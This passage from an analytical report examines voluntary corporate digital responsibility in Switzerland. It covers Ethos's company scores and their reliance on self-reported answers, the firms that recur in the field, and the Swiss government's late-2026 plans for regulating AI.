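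Most of the documented links between the Centre and these organisations are appearances at the Shift conferences. Zahn reported that the Geneva foundation and Swiss Insights held their joint session there in 2022, and Ethos presented its company scores in 2023. In 2024 Ethos interviewed Diethelm for a podcast, introducing her as founder of the "Shifting Society" think tank without naming the Centre. Neither Digitale Gesellschaft nor the university's initiative appears in the published accounts of the 2022 and 2023 conferences.

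Appearing at the same event does not show that one organisation influenced another. Diethelm also sat on the Ethos board in 2020, when Ethos published its expectations of companies, but that is not evidence that she wrote any of them.

The same few companies appear repeatedly in this field. Swisscom has an ethics board that Diethelm described in detail, one of the first two trust labels and the highest Ethos score. Swiss Re has a label, contributed to the starter kit and answered the Ethos questionnaire every year. Mobiliar appears in Diethelm's chapter, the starter kit, and the Shift and economiesuisse programmes. These companies may well be better than most, but we can learn little about other companies from their enthusiasm.

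### Is voluntary responsibility spreading?

The Ethos data are the best available evidence on the others, at least among large listed companies. In its latest figures, for 2025, Ethos found that 16 percent of companies in the SMI Expanded, an index of about 50 of the largest Swiss shares, had adopted ethical principles for AI. Only 6 percent had published principles on digital responsibility in general, which Ethos called clearly inadequate.

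Ethos has seven expectations of companies:

- adopt a code of digital responsibility
- be open about digital practices
- meet the highest standards of data protection
- set ethical principles for the use of AI
- stay out of sensitive digital activities
- make the transition fair for employees and society
- reduce the environmental footprint of digital technology

From 2021 to 2023, Ethos worked with EthicsGrade, a British rating firm, to score companies on all seven. Its *Corporate Digital Responsibility of SMI Expanded Index Companies* (2023) explains the method. Companies had three months to answer a questionnaire, while analysts tried to answer the same questions from websites, annual reports and other public documents. The analysts then combined the two sets of answers. Of the 122 questions, 98 counted towards a score from 0 to 100.

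The average was 10.5 points in 2021, 22.8 in 2022 and 27.5 in 2023. Swisscom led in 2022 with 87 points, ahead of Zurich Insurance with 72 and Sonova, a maker of hearing aids, with 68. It led again in 2023 with 91. The average for responsible AI was much lower, at 13.9 points in 2022 and 17.4 in 2023.

Much of the rise came from answers that outsiders cannot check. On public information alone, the average rose from 8.5 points in 2021 to 15.6 in 2023, a gain of about 7 points instead of 17, and Swisscom scored 40 points instead of 91. More companies also answered the questionnaire in the later rounds (12 in 2021, 18 in 2022 and 16 in 2023), and those that answered tended to score higher. This can't explain the whole rise, because the average among companies that answered also rose, from 16.1 to 42.8 points, though some of them may simply have learned what Ethos was looking for.

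Ethos ended the scored study after 2023 and now collects the data for its general sustainability ratings. It had announced that it would use only public information from then on, so the fairest comparison for 2025 is with the public figures from 2023:

| Share of companies with | 2023, including private answers | 2023, public information only | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cybersecurity strategy | 84% | 78% | 90% |
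| a chief digital officer (in 2025, or equivalent) | 46% | 38% | 53% |
| ethical principles for AI | 16% | 10% | 16% |
| a code or principles of digital responsibility | 22% | 4% | 6% (published) |

Everything has improved on that comparison, but the last two rows are based on very few companies. The rise from 4 to 6 percent is about one more company in two years, while the use of AI grew enormously.

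A score based on published documents shows what a company is willing to commit to in public, which is useful because customers and shareholders can hold the company to it. But the score can't show whether employees follow the documents or whether the company treats customers any better. A careful company that publishes little will score badly, and one that engages in ethics washing can score well. The questionnaire only partly solves this because it relies on companies' descriptions of themselves.

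In 2023 companies scored highest on transparency (50.9 points) and data protection (44.5), which were already regulated by law. Nearly all the companies had a public privacy policy, which European law requires, and a stricter Swiss data protection law took effect that September. They scored lowest on sensitive activities, social impact and AI, where they were mostly free to choose. Cybersecurity is also widespread, but a company that neglects it is likely to suffer the damage itself. The figures suggest that companies act mainly when the law or their own interest gives them a reason to, and that practices that depend on goodwill alone have spread slowly.

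### Swiss AI regulation in late 2026

Switzerland still has no general law on AI. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) describes the government's plan in *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview published on 28 October 2026. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI Convention and write it into Swiss law. The government wants to change the law sector by sector where possible. General rules will cover only areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection.

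The draft law will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Officials were supposed to prepare it by the end of 2026, and the public consultation is now due in spring 2027. Parliament must then debate the bill, so binding rules are probably years away. Existing laws, including the data protection law, continue to apply to AI.

The government wants to handle the rest through voluntary measures: talks within industries, guidelines, industry standards and commitments by companies. The Swiss federal government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports a meeting in February at which politicians, businesses, academics and civil society groups broadly supported this combination. They reasoned that laws usually take several years, while voluntary measures can start sooner. This is also Diethelm's main argument for voluntary measures.

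In October OFCOM published a guide for associations and companies that want to write an AI code of conduct. It contains ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a process for agreeing on a code. It should help companies that have put this off because they didn't know where to begin. It may also take some business from consultants, although a company that copies the passages without discussing them gains very little. Using the guide is voluntary, as is having a code.

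The most serious dangers of AI are also on the political agenda. In November 2026 the Federal Council opposed a parliamentary motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shared some of the concerns behind it (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). Switzerland will host an international AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with trustworthy AI as one of its two main themes.
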